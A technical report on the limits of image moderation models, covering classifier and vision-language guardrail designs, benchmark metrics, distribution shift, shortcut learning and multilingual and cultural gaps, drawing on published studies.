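# Limits of image moderation models outside their training languages, visual domains and deployment settings

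## What an image moderation model does and what its benchmark score means

An image moderation model, or image guardrail, is a program that takes an image, sometimes with text, and outputs a verdict on whether the image breaks a policy. The policy is a written set of rules for which images a particular product or place allows. Online platforms use these models alongside human moderators because users upload far more images than people could look at. Researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled images, and developers usually publish the scores when they release a model.

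A guardrail can screen pictures as users upload them, check an image generator's output before anyone sees it, or filter what reaches another AI model. In each case somebody is waiting while the guardrail runs, which is why *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts speed as part of a guardrail's quality. Guardrails can also check whole datasets offline. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) applied its model of the same name to the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a standard collection for training vision systems, and the model rated about 20,000 of them (1.5%) unsafe.

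Most image moderation models use one of two designs. The two differ in how they handle, for example, a photograph from a leaflet on breast self-examination.

### Classifiers with fixed categories

In the older design, a neural network called an image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a much smaller classifier turns those numbers into scores for a few categories. The developers choose the categories before training, and users cannot change them afterwards. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five popular classifiers of this type. Four rely on CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on about 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

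The part of the model after the encoder can be tiny. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw* page documents a module in the company's data-preparation software that passes the 768 numbers CLIP produces for an image through four layers to produce one score for "not safe for work" content. The leaflet photograph would also get such a score, but the site's operator could not tell from the score alone whether the picture was pornographic or medical.

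NudeNet, another of the five classifiers, gives more detail but covers a narrow subject. Qu and colleagues tested a version that its developers had trained from scratch on labelled photographs, without a ready-made encoder such as CLIP. The current version, from the developer notai-tech, is a detector that draws boxes around parts of the body and gives each box one of 18 labels and a confidence score. For the leaflet, it would probably return a box labelled as an exposed female breast, with a confidence score of, say, 0.8. The site's own code would then determine whether to remove the image. The detector has no label for a clinic or a weapon.

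Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, took a different approach with Q16, which covers offensive content in general. Training produces two reference lists of numbers, one for acceptable images and one for inappropriate ones. Q16 measures how closely CLIP's numbers for a new image match each reference in direction (cosine similarity) and assigns the label of the closer one. The training images came from a database that 2,716 people had rated on a moral scale. Schramowski and colleagues kept only the 962 images with clearly negative ratings and the 712 with clearly positive ones, so their accuracy of 96.3% was measured on clear cases. When they ran Q16 on ImageNet, it also flagged gas masks, ticks and spiders. They warned that the model may mainly reflect the annotators' moral views, and they advised inspecting flagged images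 rather than deleting them automatically.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers must keep retraining fixed-category classifiers as new policies arrive.

### Vision-language models with a written policy

A vision-language model takes images and text together and outputs text, so moderators can supply their policy along with each image. LlavaGuard, an early example, has a default policy with nine categories, including nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty. Each category has a guideline that lists what an image should not contain and what it can contain. For each image, LlavaGuard outputs a rating (safe or unsafe), the category that fits best, and a short rationale.

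A policy differs from a list of categories because it also includes guidelines that specify what is allowed within each one. An operator of LlavaGuard can move an item from "should not" to "can", or declare a whole category harmless. A health site could therefore allow the leaflet photograph and a children's site could block it using the same model, provided that the model follows the policy it is given. To teach it to do so, Helff and colleagues took images labelled "unsafe", rewrote the policy so that the violated category no longer counted, and changed the label to "safe".

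ShieldGemma 2, a Google model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), handles one policy at a time. The prompt contains the policy and asks whether the image violates it, and the answer must start with "Yes" or "No". Users need not take that word as the result. Google's ShieldGemma Team, in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), computes a score from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words:

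$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

Here LL is the logarithm of a word's probability, T is a temperature that increases or reduces the contrast between the words' probabilities, and α moves the score towards one half. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, then with T = 1 and α = 0 the score is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. Raising α to 0.1 makes it 0.7/1.1, or 0.64.

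Two other guardrails of this kind grew out of chatbot moderation. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, checks a user's message, a chatbot's reply or both. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* card lists 14 categories, including violent crimes and election misinformation. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which NVIDIA released in June 2026, takes a user's message and, optionally, an image, a chatbot's reply and a custom policy, in any of 12 languages. It has a fast mode that outputs only labels and a slower one that writes its reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning helps people who audit decisions, but *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did not consistently improve the verdicts.

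### Thresholds and scores

To turn a score into a decision, somebody must pick a threshold, the score above which the system flags an image. If the leaflet photograph scores 0.64, a site with a threshold of 0.5 flags it and a site with a threshold of 0.8 does not. The right threshold depends on which error is more harmful. An operator worried about missed violations will set it low and accept more false alarms.

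Benchmarks count both kinds of error. Take a made-up test of 100 images, half of which violate the policy:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Permitted images | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Recall is the share of violating images that the model flags: 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged images that really violate the rules: 45 of 55, or 82%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted images that the model flags, which is 10 of 50, or 20%. F1 combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean:

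$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.82 \times 0.90}{0.82 + 0.90} \approx 0.86$$

A lower threshold can only add flagged images, so recall and the false positive rate rise together (or stay put), and precision usually falls.

None of these numbers means much alone. A useless model that flagged all 100 images would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a predecessor of Llama Guard 4, failed in the opposite way when Helff and colleagues tested it. It flagged almost nothing, which gave it a precision of 100% but a recall of 0.56%. The scores also depend on what the developer counted. For Llama Guard 4, Meta reports a recall of 41% and a false positive rate of 9% on prompts with a single image. Those figures are for chatbot replies to such prompts, averaged over the hazard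 categories, so they don't show how well the model would sort a folder of photographs.

The same model can also score very differently on two tests. On the test set of Helff and colleagues, the larger LlavaGuard model, with 7 billion parameters, had a recall of 91% and a precision of 88%. Its reported balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of permitted images that pass, implies that it flagged about 10% of permitted images. Google's team then ran the model on roughly 500 computer-generated images, with Google's own policy on violence in the prompt. Recall was 100% and precision 40%. Since 32% of those images violated the policy, these figures mean that the model flagged about 71% of the permitted images.

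Google's test was hardly neutral, since Google wrote the policy, generated the images and was presenting a rival model, for which it had also picked the best threshold. But LlavaGuard itself was the same in both tests. The 88% depended on the set of images, the policy and the mix of violating and permitted pictures as well as on the model, as any benchmark score does.

### What developers warn about

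Some developers acknowledge this dependence. PolicyShiftGuard-7B is a vision-language guardrail from July 2026 that Song and colleagues trained to change its verdict when the policy changes. In the model card, the short description released with the model, they call it a research checkpoint and warn that it may fail with "policies, languages, visual domains, or deployment settings not represented in the benchmark". They also say that outputs "should not be treated as legal or compliance advice" and ask users to evaluate the model with explicit policies, not as a universal safety classifier.

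The benchmark behind that warning contains 265 images and 28 policy variants in seven risk categories. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the policies mainly in English and in a uniform, structured style, and that they did not study video, conversations or changing web pages. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about how the model would handle a rulebook written in Thai or in the style of a statute. The card doesn't estimate how much worse the model would do in such cases, since that would require testing it on them. Its warning covers untested uses rather than measured failures.

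Other developers' models have different language limits. Google trained ShieldGemma 2 on English data only. In *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta asks developers using Llama Guard 4 to keep the text that accompanies an image in English and leaves the testing of other languages to them. Nemotron 3.5 covers 12 languages, but according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) card, people wrote the prompts in English and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. Good results on translated prompts are weaker evidence of how well the model handles what Arabic or Korean speakers actually write.

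Each model has different limits on the kinds of image it can moderate. Meta does not support the use of Llama Guard 4 on AI-generated images and did not design it to classify images without text. ShieldGemma 2 is intended for single images, including AI-generated ones, but Google excludes cases where the harm arises from the combination of a picture and the words printed on it, which rules out many memes. Nemotron 3.5 is weak on scanned documents. It flagged 6% of the images in a set of them that NVIDIA assumed to be harmless, compared with 0.1% in a set of school diagrams.

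Models that accept any policy as text can still have trouble with some policies. Google fine-tuned ShieldGemma 2 for only three (sexual content, dangerous content and violence), and Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes the model as "highly sensitive" to how users word their rules. Two operators who word the same rule differently may therefore get different verdicts. Meta notes that defamation, intellectual property and election claims can require up-to-date facts, and it recommends a more complex system than Llama Guard 4 alone for products where these categories matter a great deal.

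Developers mostly leave it to deployers to determine whether a model suits their setting. Google acknowledges that its training and evaluation data may not represent real-world use. NVIDIA calls Nemotron 3.5 ready for commercial use but, in the same model card, asks for additional testing on data from the intended use. Singh and colleagues tell users to audit the model against their own policies, user populations and deployment contexts. Meta goes furthest. Under its licence, users are solely responsible for judging whether the model is appropriate for their purpose, and they bear the risk of relying on its outputs.

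## Why a high benchmark score may not carry over

An operator who has to judge whether a guardrail suits its own site usually starts from a published score. Suppose a second-hand marketplace wants to keep weapons off its pages and finds a model with a good one. Its reasoning might go like this:

- The model scored well on the benchmark.
- The benchmark's images resemble the photographs our sellers upload.
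- The benchmark's labels match our rules.
- So the model will do well on our site.

The developer can vouch for the score, but it has never seen the marketplace's uploads or read its rules, so it can't vouch that the benchmark resembles those uploads or matches those rules. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, gives a reason to doubt the resemblance. Most benchmarks draw on the same kind of material as the training data: everyday photographs, short English captions and generic questions. Models in use also receive charts, documents and screenshots, and a model that does well on the familiar material may do much worse on these.

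### Input shift, rule shift and prevalence

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. If x is an image, with any accompanying text, and y is its correct label (1 if it violates the policy, 0 if it doesn't), then P(x) describes how often each kind of image appears, P(y|x) how likely a particular image is to count as a violation, and P(y) how common violations are overall. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers used many names for the same shift and sometimes one name for different shifts. They proposed the term "dataset shift" for any difference in the joint distribution P(y, x) between training and use, and defined three main forms, which this report calls input shift (their "covariate shift"), rule shift ("concept shift") and a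 change in prevalence ("prior probability shift").

| Form | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | The benchmark has sharp press photographs of guns, and sellers upload dim phone pictures of them |
| Rule shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | The benchmark permits kitchen knives, and the marketplace bans all blades |
| Change in prevalence | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | Half of the benchmark's images violate the rules, but only one upload in a thousand does |

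A high benchmark score may not carry over if the images in deployment differ from those in the benchmark (input shift) or if the platform's rules label the same images differently (rule shift). For example, allowing a picture of a bread knife could be correct on the benchmark but a miss on a marketplace that bans knives.

A change in prevalence is easier to overlook. Every upload may look like something in the benchmark, and every label may agree with the marketplace's rules, but prohibited images may make up a much smaller share of the uploads. Recall and the false positive rate can then stay the same while precision falls sharply, because most of the flagged images are permitted ones. The benchmark therefore has to resemble the marketplace's overall mix of images as well as the individual images.

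Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term "prior probability shift" only for problems in which the label causes the data, as a disease causes symptoms. In moderation, the image and the rules determine the label, so a change in the prevalence of violations also changes P(x), the distribution of images. Such a change still deserves a separate name, because the distribution of images within both the violating and permitted groups stays the same.

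These forms of distribution shift rarely occur alone. *Machine Learning Q and AI*, a machine learning book, points out that a change in P(x) or P(y|x) will usually change P(y) too, unless the changes cancel out. A marketplace that opens in a second country gets different photographs (P(x)), different laws (P(y|x)) and a different share of violations (P(y)). Cases in which P(x) and P(y|x) change together are probably routine for a moderation model, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues set them aside because they considered them rarer than the others and so hard that they were impossible to solve.

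### A bound on error in a new domain

How much worse can a classifier do when it moves? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit. They call the place where the classifier learned the source domain (S) and the place where it will work the target domain (T). Leaving out a term for the uncertainty that comes from having only a finite sample of images, the limit is:

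$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

Here h is the classifier, H is the family of classifiers it belongs to, and ε is the share of images that h misclassifies. A benchmark roughly measures the source error, ε_S(h).

The middle term depends on how different the two collections of images look to classifiers of this family. The divergence d is twice the largest gap, across all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images. Estimating d requires no labels. To estimate a closely related quantity, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The fewer mistakes it makes, the further apart the domains are. The marketplace could try this on its unlabelled uploads.

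The last term, λ, is the lowest total error (source plus target) that any one classifier in the family can reach. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both source and target, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

Differences in rules increase λ. Suppose the benchmark and the marketplace had exactly the same images, but 20% of them, all kitchen knives, were allowed under one set of rules and banned under the other. Any verdict a classifier gave on a knife would be wrong under one set of rules, so its two error rates would add up to at least 20%. λ would therefore be at least 0.2, even though the divergence is zero. A model with an error of 5% on the benchmark would have an error of between 15% and 25% on the marketplace. Collecting more unlabelled uploads would never reveal this, so someone has to label images under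 the marketplace's own rules.

Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labelling to be small in practice. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group of email users and applied to a new user, which assumes that people generally agree about what spam is. That assumption may not hold for image moderation, because content policies often differ on purpose.

Guardrails that take a policy as input along with the image can partly avoid this problem. The same knife under a lenient policy and under a strict one is then two different inputs, and one model can classify both correctly, so λ can be small. But a policy unlike any in the training data is an unfamiliar input, which increases the divergence term instead. The approach also depends on the model using the policy text, which its training may not have taught it to do.

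The bound gives a maximum error, and a model's actual error may be far lower. For networks with billions of parameters, the sampling term left out above would make that maximum too high to be a useful limit. The bound still helps an operator distinguish what unlabelled images can and can't show.

### Shortcuts

Two models can have the same error rate on their source data for different reasons. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a "shortcut" as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by position instead of shape, so it did very well on new images with the same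 layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere.

In one real case, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well by combining the hospital's identity with how common pneumonia was there.

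The same thing could happen with guns. Imagine a benchmark in which most gun pictures are film stills with dark backgrounds, and a model that pays no attention to guns and flags whatever is dark:

| | Benchmark | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Gun pictures with a dark background | 475 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Permitted pictures with a dark background | 25 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Correct verdicts from flagging dark pictures | 950 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |

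The model classifies 95% of images correctly on the benchmark but only 40% on the marketplace, which is worse than tossing a coin. Sellers on the marketplace photograph guns on a table in daylight and lamps in the evening. The rules and the share of guns are the same in both settings, and only the backgrounds differ.

Developers normally test a model on images set aside at random from the collection that supplied the training data. Such a test can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training images, but not that it relies on this shortcut. Dark backgrounds go with guns in the test images too, so a model using the shortcut might get the same 95% as one that really recognised guns. Geirhos and colleagues argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, since very large collections also contain systematic biases. A test set that differs systematically from the training data, such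 as one showing guns on white backgrounds, does expose a shortcut.

### Fine-tuning on one dataset

A guardrail can also learn the format and biases of its training data. Developers often make a guardrail by supervised fine-tuning of a general vision-language model on prompts paired with the answers they want. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of those answers more probable, whether the word expresses a judgement about the image or is there only because the dataset always includes it. If every prompt lists the same nine categories and every answer is a record with a rating, a category and a rationale, the model learns that format along with the judgement, and it also learns the annotators' leanings on borderline pictures. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* argues that this makes such models highly sensitive to the policy template and the style of the data.

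Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeVision* that training on only one question-and-answer pair per image, as LlavaGuard does, makes a model overfit to the moderation task and lose some of its ability to understand images and follow policies. They generated six different pairs per image for their own guardrail. Text moderation has a similar problem. According to *UniGuard* (2026), a guardrail trained on one interface, such as users' prompts, often fails on another, such as the log of an AI agent's actions, even when the harm is identical.

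*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, by Caiyong Piao and colleagues, shows how large the effect can be. It compares QwenGuard-7B, a fine-tuned guardrail from the LlavaGuard project, with a baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is a general model without moderation training. A third model was trained on the same data as QwenGuard, but with reinforcement learning.

| | LlavaGuard benchmark | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench | Average of four general tests |
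|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (baseline) | 57.08 | 41.71 | 48.68 | 56.92 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 84.57 | 43.56 | 32.76 | 35.98 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.78 | 62.39 | 45.59 | 57.02 |

Nearly all of QwenGuard's apparent gain from fine-tuning is limited to the LlavaGuard benchmark, where it scores 27 points above the baseline. Its lead shrinks to 2 points on UnsafeBench, and it falls 16 points behind on SafeEditBench, which applies five policies to the same pictures. QwenGuard's own score drops from 84.57 on the LlavaGuard benchmark to 43.56 on UnsafeBench, but this proves little on its own because the baseline also does worse on UnsafeBench, which may simply be a harder test.

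QwenGuard's UnsafeBench results vary more by category than the overall score suggests. It beat the baseline on sexual images (51.2 against 35.5) and shocking ones (74.2 against 47.2), but did worse on violence (50 against 69.1) and on spam (3.7 against 23), which LlavaGuard's policy doesn't cover. Both the images and the policy differ between the two benchmarks, so the comparison can't show how much each difference affected the scores.

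The general tests consist of image questions unrelated to moderation. On one of them, the multiple-choice test BLINK, QwenGuard scored 12.05, which is below random guessing. An example in the paper suggests that this happened because QwenGuard returned its usual safety record instead of answering the question. Some of the fall to 35.98 may therefore reflect a fixed answer format rather than lost knowledge. A fixed format would still be a problem for an operator who wants to change the instructions.

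Piao and colleagues propose reinforcement learning as the remedy. The model generates its own answer for an image and a policy, and it receives a reward if the verdict matches the label. Training makes rewarded answers more likely without prescribing their wording. According to the supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, example answers written by people or other models can distort the model's existing knowledge, whereas reinforcement learning works with answers the model was already likely to give. The results fit this explanation. Compared with QwenGuard, the new model scored 13 points lower on the LlavaGuard benchmark and 19 points higher on UnsafeBench, and it kept its general abilities.

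It still scored 3 points below the baseline on SafeEditBench, a small test of 128 images, so moderation training of either kind left the model slightly or much worse at switching between policies than no such training. Supervised fine-tuning does not always cause such losses, however. When Piao and colleagues fine-tuned the baseline on detailed descriptions of about 100,000 unsafe images, with no verdicts in the answers, it scored 66.96 on UnsafeBench and still averaged 53.37 on the general tests. The content of the example answers seems to matter as much as the training method.

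A second comparison, by Xu and colleagues, also comes from a team presenting a rival model. Their SafeVision-8B had an accuracy of 92.0% on test images from its own dataset, almost 9 points above GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024. Its lead was only 1 point on UnsafeBench but 14 points on LlavaGuard's data, so a lead can carry over to another benchmark.

### Models that have seen nearly everything

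Larger models and datasets might reduce input shift, but they would not help with rule shift, because a model cannot learn from images of knives whether a particular marketplace allows them. The argument about input shift is that the largest vision-language models have trained on a good part of the public web, so hardly any image should be new to them and the divergence in the bound should be close to zero. Some evidence supports this argument.

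For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained the CLIP encoder from scratch on 57 million web images, excluding paintings, sketches and other renditions. It identified the objects in renditions 18% of the time, compared with 40% for a version trained on equally many random web images, renditions included. The two were about equally good on photographs. So web-scale training helps, but largely because the web contains the kind of image in question. The objection holds for styles that are common online but is weaker for rare ones.

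Large general models also seem to perform better than narrow guardrails on unfamiliar test sets. Xu and colleagues ran several models on six public datasets that each cover one kind of unsafe image, such as weapons or cigarettes. GPT-4o averaged 83.5%, while the largest LlavaGuard model, with 34 billion parameters, averaged 36.2% and scored 0% on two of the sets. One of those two sets shows self-harm, which is among LlavaGuard's own categories, so the zero may have more to do with how its answers were matched to the labels than with what it can recognise. NudeNet, which only detects nudity, scored zero on five of the sets. It would have been right about any permitted image it left unflagged, so those five sets apparently contained no permitted images. GPT-4o's average is therefore mostly a measure of recall and is little guide to how often it raises false alarms.

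GPT-4o was less accurate when it had to separate unsafe images from very similar safe ones. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's data and used an image editor to change only the detail that broke the policy, producing 1,510 pairs. Each model saw one image at a time, with the policy in the prompt. None of the eight models exceeded 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o reached 63.1% and recognised only 39% of the unsafe images. The most common error was to call both images in a pair safe. GPT-4o had reached only 68.1% on LlavaGuard's original images, so the editing does not explain most of its errors.

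In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tested 40 open vision-language models, some of them from 2026, for shortcuts. They asked the models whether an object was in a picture. Some questions were about random objects and others about objects the scene suggests, such as a remote control in a living room that doesn't have one. Among 18 of the models, rankings on random and suggested objects were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.15). On two image collections where 80% of the questions were misleading, the model with the lowest error on ordinary questions was wrong about 30% of the time.

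On a third collection, COCO, the same model was wrong only about 6% of the time, and nearly all the other models also did well. COCO is one of the most widely used collections in the field, so familiarity with it may partly explain these results, which would support the objection. The results on the other two collections suggest that a moderation model could make errors on pictures like an empty holster or a shooting range with no gun in sight. Confidence scores may not help to find such errors. When Mohammad and Younis pasted text onto an image to deny the presence of a visible object, the models misled by the text still had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean images.

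These experiments did not include the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may well do better. But the largest models can be too slow for moderation. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o took about 5 seconds per image, while SafeVision-8B took 0.3 seconds.

A model's training data also stops at a certain date, while the material on the web keeps changing. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared language models trained on earlier prompts with models trained on prompts from the period of the test. The earlier models gave the worse answer more often as more months passed, and a similar pattern appeared across user groups and regions. The study used only text, but the pictures people upload also change as new memes and image generators appear.

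## Languages and cultural meaning

When a marketplace opens in a second country, the language of its uploads usually changes, and a score measured in English may no longer apply. Language enters image moderation in four places:

- Words inside the picture, such as a meme's caption or the writing on a placard. The model has to read these from the pixels.
- Text sent with the picture, such as a listing's title or a question to a chatbot. The model receives this text directly.
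- The policy and other instructions in the prompt. An operator in Jakarta might write its rules in Indonesian, or apply English rules to Indonesian uploads.
- The judgements of the people who labelled the data. Their background affects what they regard as hateful, obscene or harmless.

The words in an image, the accompanying text and the policy are all inputs to the model, so changing the language of any of them is an input shift. Changing the annotators is a rule shift because it changes the correct labels, even if both groups of annotators apply the same written policy.

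A claim that a guardrail supports Thai could refer to any of these places. Benchmarks often vary the language in one place and leave the rest in English, as PolicyShiftGuard does with its policies.

### From caption to verdict

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, describe an Arabic meme in which somebody reacts with exaggerated innocence to a partner's complaint. The caption means roughly "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers take it as harmless exaggeration, but a literal English translation led a model to flag it as hate speech. To judge the meme correctly, a model has to complete four steps:

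| Step | Correct result | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Read the script | The model recovers the Arabic words | It describes the person but ignores or garbles the caption |
| Understand the words | "Hate" is an exaggeration here | It takes the word literally |
| Connect words and picture | The caption belongs to a couple's quarrel | It treats the caption as a general statement about girls |
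| Apply the rule | A complaint to a partner does not attack a protected group | It explains the joke correctly and flags the meme anyway |

A model that cannot read Arabic at all may correctly allow this meme because it misses the caption's meaning, but it would also allow a hateful caption on the same picture. Such errors would barely lower its score on a test with few hateful memes.

A wrong verdict alone does not show whether the model failed to read the caption, understand the meme or apply the rule. Researchers can find out by doing one step for the model, such as typing the caption into the prompt. If that corrects the verdict, the model had trouble reading the caption. If the model can read the caption and explain the meme but still gives the wrong verdict, either it misapplied the rule or the label is one that other people would dispute.

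### Reading words in pictures

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, gave five large vision-language models the same memes in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, with and without the caption typed into the prompt. Adding the typed caption generally improved accuracy in every language except English, which suggests that the models were worse at reading the other languages from an image.

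The size of the effect varied by model. Measured against labels from US annotators, LLaVA OneVision's accuracy on Hindi memes rose from 58.2% to 64.1%, and InternVL2's rose from 48.4%, slightly worse than random guessing, to 59.1%. GPT-4o gained less than two points. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may read Hindi better, but an operator can repeat the check on any model in an afternoon.

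Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, tested PALO and Parrot, two open models whose developers added languages only in the last stage of training. That stage teaches models to follow instructions, often using data translated from English. Both models reliably recognised English words in images but rarely read words in other languages. They gave fewer harmful answers in those languages because they had not understood the requests in the images, not because they refused more often, a pattern Malik and colleagues call "safety-by-failure".

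By contrast, Qwen3-VL, whose developers used multilingual data throughout training, continued to refuse harmful requests across the 12 languages in the study. Its rate of harmful answers was lowest in English.

PALO, Parrot and Qwen3-VL are assistants. When an assistant cannot read a harmful request, it often gives a harmless answer, which makes it look safe. The same weakness in a guardrail leads to missed violations, because a guardrail that cannot read a hateful caption lets the picture through. A low rate of harmful answers in Urdu or Bengali is therefore no evidence that a guardrail built on the same model would work in those languages, and may even suggest that it would not.

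### Risk in the image and risk in the text

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of text and images on a larger scale. It contains 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish. In 49,440 pairs, most of the harm is in the image and the question is fairly mild. In the other 51,000, the text is harmful and the image is harmless, such as a question about fraud paired with a picture of an ordinary office.

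Shi and colleagues built the English version first, then translated it. Where an image contained words, they redrew it with the translated words in a suitable font. People checked that the redrawn images were readable, checked the translations, and removed or corrected faulty pairs.

They then ran 11 open vision-language models and measured how often each gave a harmful answer. GPT-5 judged the answers and agreed with human judges about 93% of the time. The averages, in per cent, were:

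| | English and Chinese | Eight other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harm mainly in the image | 34.39 | 31.72 |
| Harm mainly in the text | 44.14 | 47.94 |

The models gave more harmful answers in English and Chinese when the harmful content was in the image, but more in the other languages when it was in the text. Combining the two kinds of image-text pair almost removes the difference (39.34 against 39.96), so an overall score would not have shown either pattern.

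Shi and colleagues attribute the image result to comprehension, since the models connect words and pictures better in English and Chinese and so more often understand the request in a harmful image. In one example, a model understood an English image but misread the Arabic version and gave a harmless answer about something else. For harmful text, Shi and colleagues suspect that safety training covers English and Chinese better, so models that understand a request in another language are less likely to refuse it.

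The results for words inside images fit this account. Models gave harmful answers 21% of the time for pictures without words, 35% for pictures of words alone, and 40% for images combining the two. Qwen3-VL, which probably reads other languages better, was an exception to the image pattern. It gave harmful answers more often in the eight other languages (29.84%) than in English and Chinese (26.37%), which agrees with what Malik and colleagues found for the same model family.

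In the study, only English and Chinese count as "high-resource" languages (those with plenty of training data), so the comparison group includes French, German and Spanish. The comparison provides little evidence about languages with scarce data, such as Burmese or Hausa. The pattern for text also did not hold for every model. Gemma 3 gave more harmful answers to harmful text in English and Chinese than in the other languages.

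The language gap for harmful text widened between Qwen2-VL and the newer Qwen3-VL. The overall rate of harmful answers fell from 54% to 31%, and all language groups became safer, but English and Chinese improved most. The gap between those two languages and the eight others grew from 2.5 points to 11.9.

Lingua-SafetyBench tests assistants that answer users, not guardrails that classify images. Its percentages depend on whether a model understands a request, whether it refuses it and whether it is able to help, while a guardrail only has to recognise the violation. The 47.94% figure is therefore not a guardrail's miss rate, but the benchmark does give a good reason to test image and text separately in each language.

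### Translated and natively written test data

A translated benchmark costs little to produce and makes languages easy to compare, because every language has the same items. It tests whether a model can handle a familiar problem in another language. Natively written data also contains local slang, politics and taboos that an English original would not include.

Wang and colleagues tested seven general vision-language models on six existing collections of memes, in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They asked the models to label each meme first with its original caption and then with Google Translate's version of the caption in each of the other languages. Every model, strong or weak, did worse with the translated captions. This included captions translated into English, the language that systems usually translate into before moderating.

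The Arabic meme shows how translation can create a false alarm. Translation can also cause misses, as when translations from Bengali lost the sarcasm, which happened often, and made a caption look innocent. The translations were mostly decent by ordinary standards. Native speakers rated how well the English translations preserved meaning on a scale up to 4, and the averages were 3.75 for Arabic, 3.00 for Bengali and 2.89 for Spanish. Even the Arabic translations could include one that reversed a verdict.

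Some of the loss may also come from mismatched captions. Wang and colleagues translated the caption supplied as text but did not translate any words inside the image, so a model might see an Arabic caption in the picture and an English one beside it. A real system that translates only typed text would produce the same mismatch, but one that also replaced the words in the image might do better.

The German collection is also poorly suited to a study of native memes. Wang and colleagues credit it to *Multi3Hate*, whose German captions are translated from English. The collection is also small, with only 179 memes compared with 6,852 in the Bengali collection. The evidence against translating memes first therefore comes mainly from the other languages.

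Kim, An and colleagues (2026) compared translation with cultural adaptation for Korean in *KSAFE-MM*. They took MM-SafetyBench, an English set of harmful requests with images, replaced culture-specific references with Korean equivalents, and edited the images to match. The rate of harmful answers rose from 29.38% for the English originals to 38.20% for the adapted Korean version.

That rise reflects both a new language and new cultural content. Comparing plainly translated requests with culturally adapted ones better isolates the effect of adaptation. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gave harmful answers to 37.4% of the translated requests and 40.1% of the adapted ones, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. Only 8–10% of the original requests contained anything cultural to adapt, so the difference may be larger among those requests.

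The low share also shows how little a translated benchmark can cover. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a model falsely linked the May 18 Democratic Uprising in South Korea to North Korea. A benchmark about bombs and drugs would not reveal that error in any language. Kim and colleagues therefore built a second set from 533 sensitive topics collected from Korean sources. They warn against attributing the difference between the two sets to culture, because the topics, images and wording all differ. Like Lingua-SafetyBench, KSAFE-MM tests assistants.

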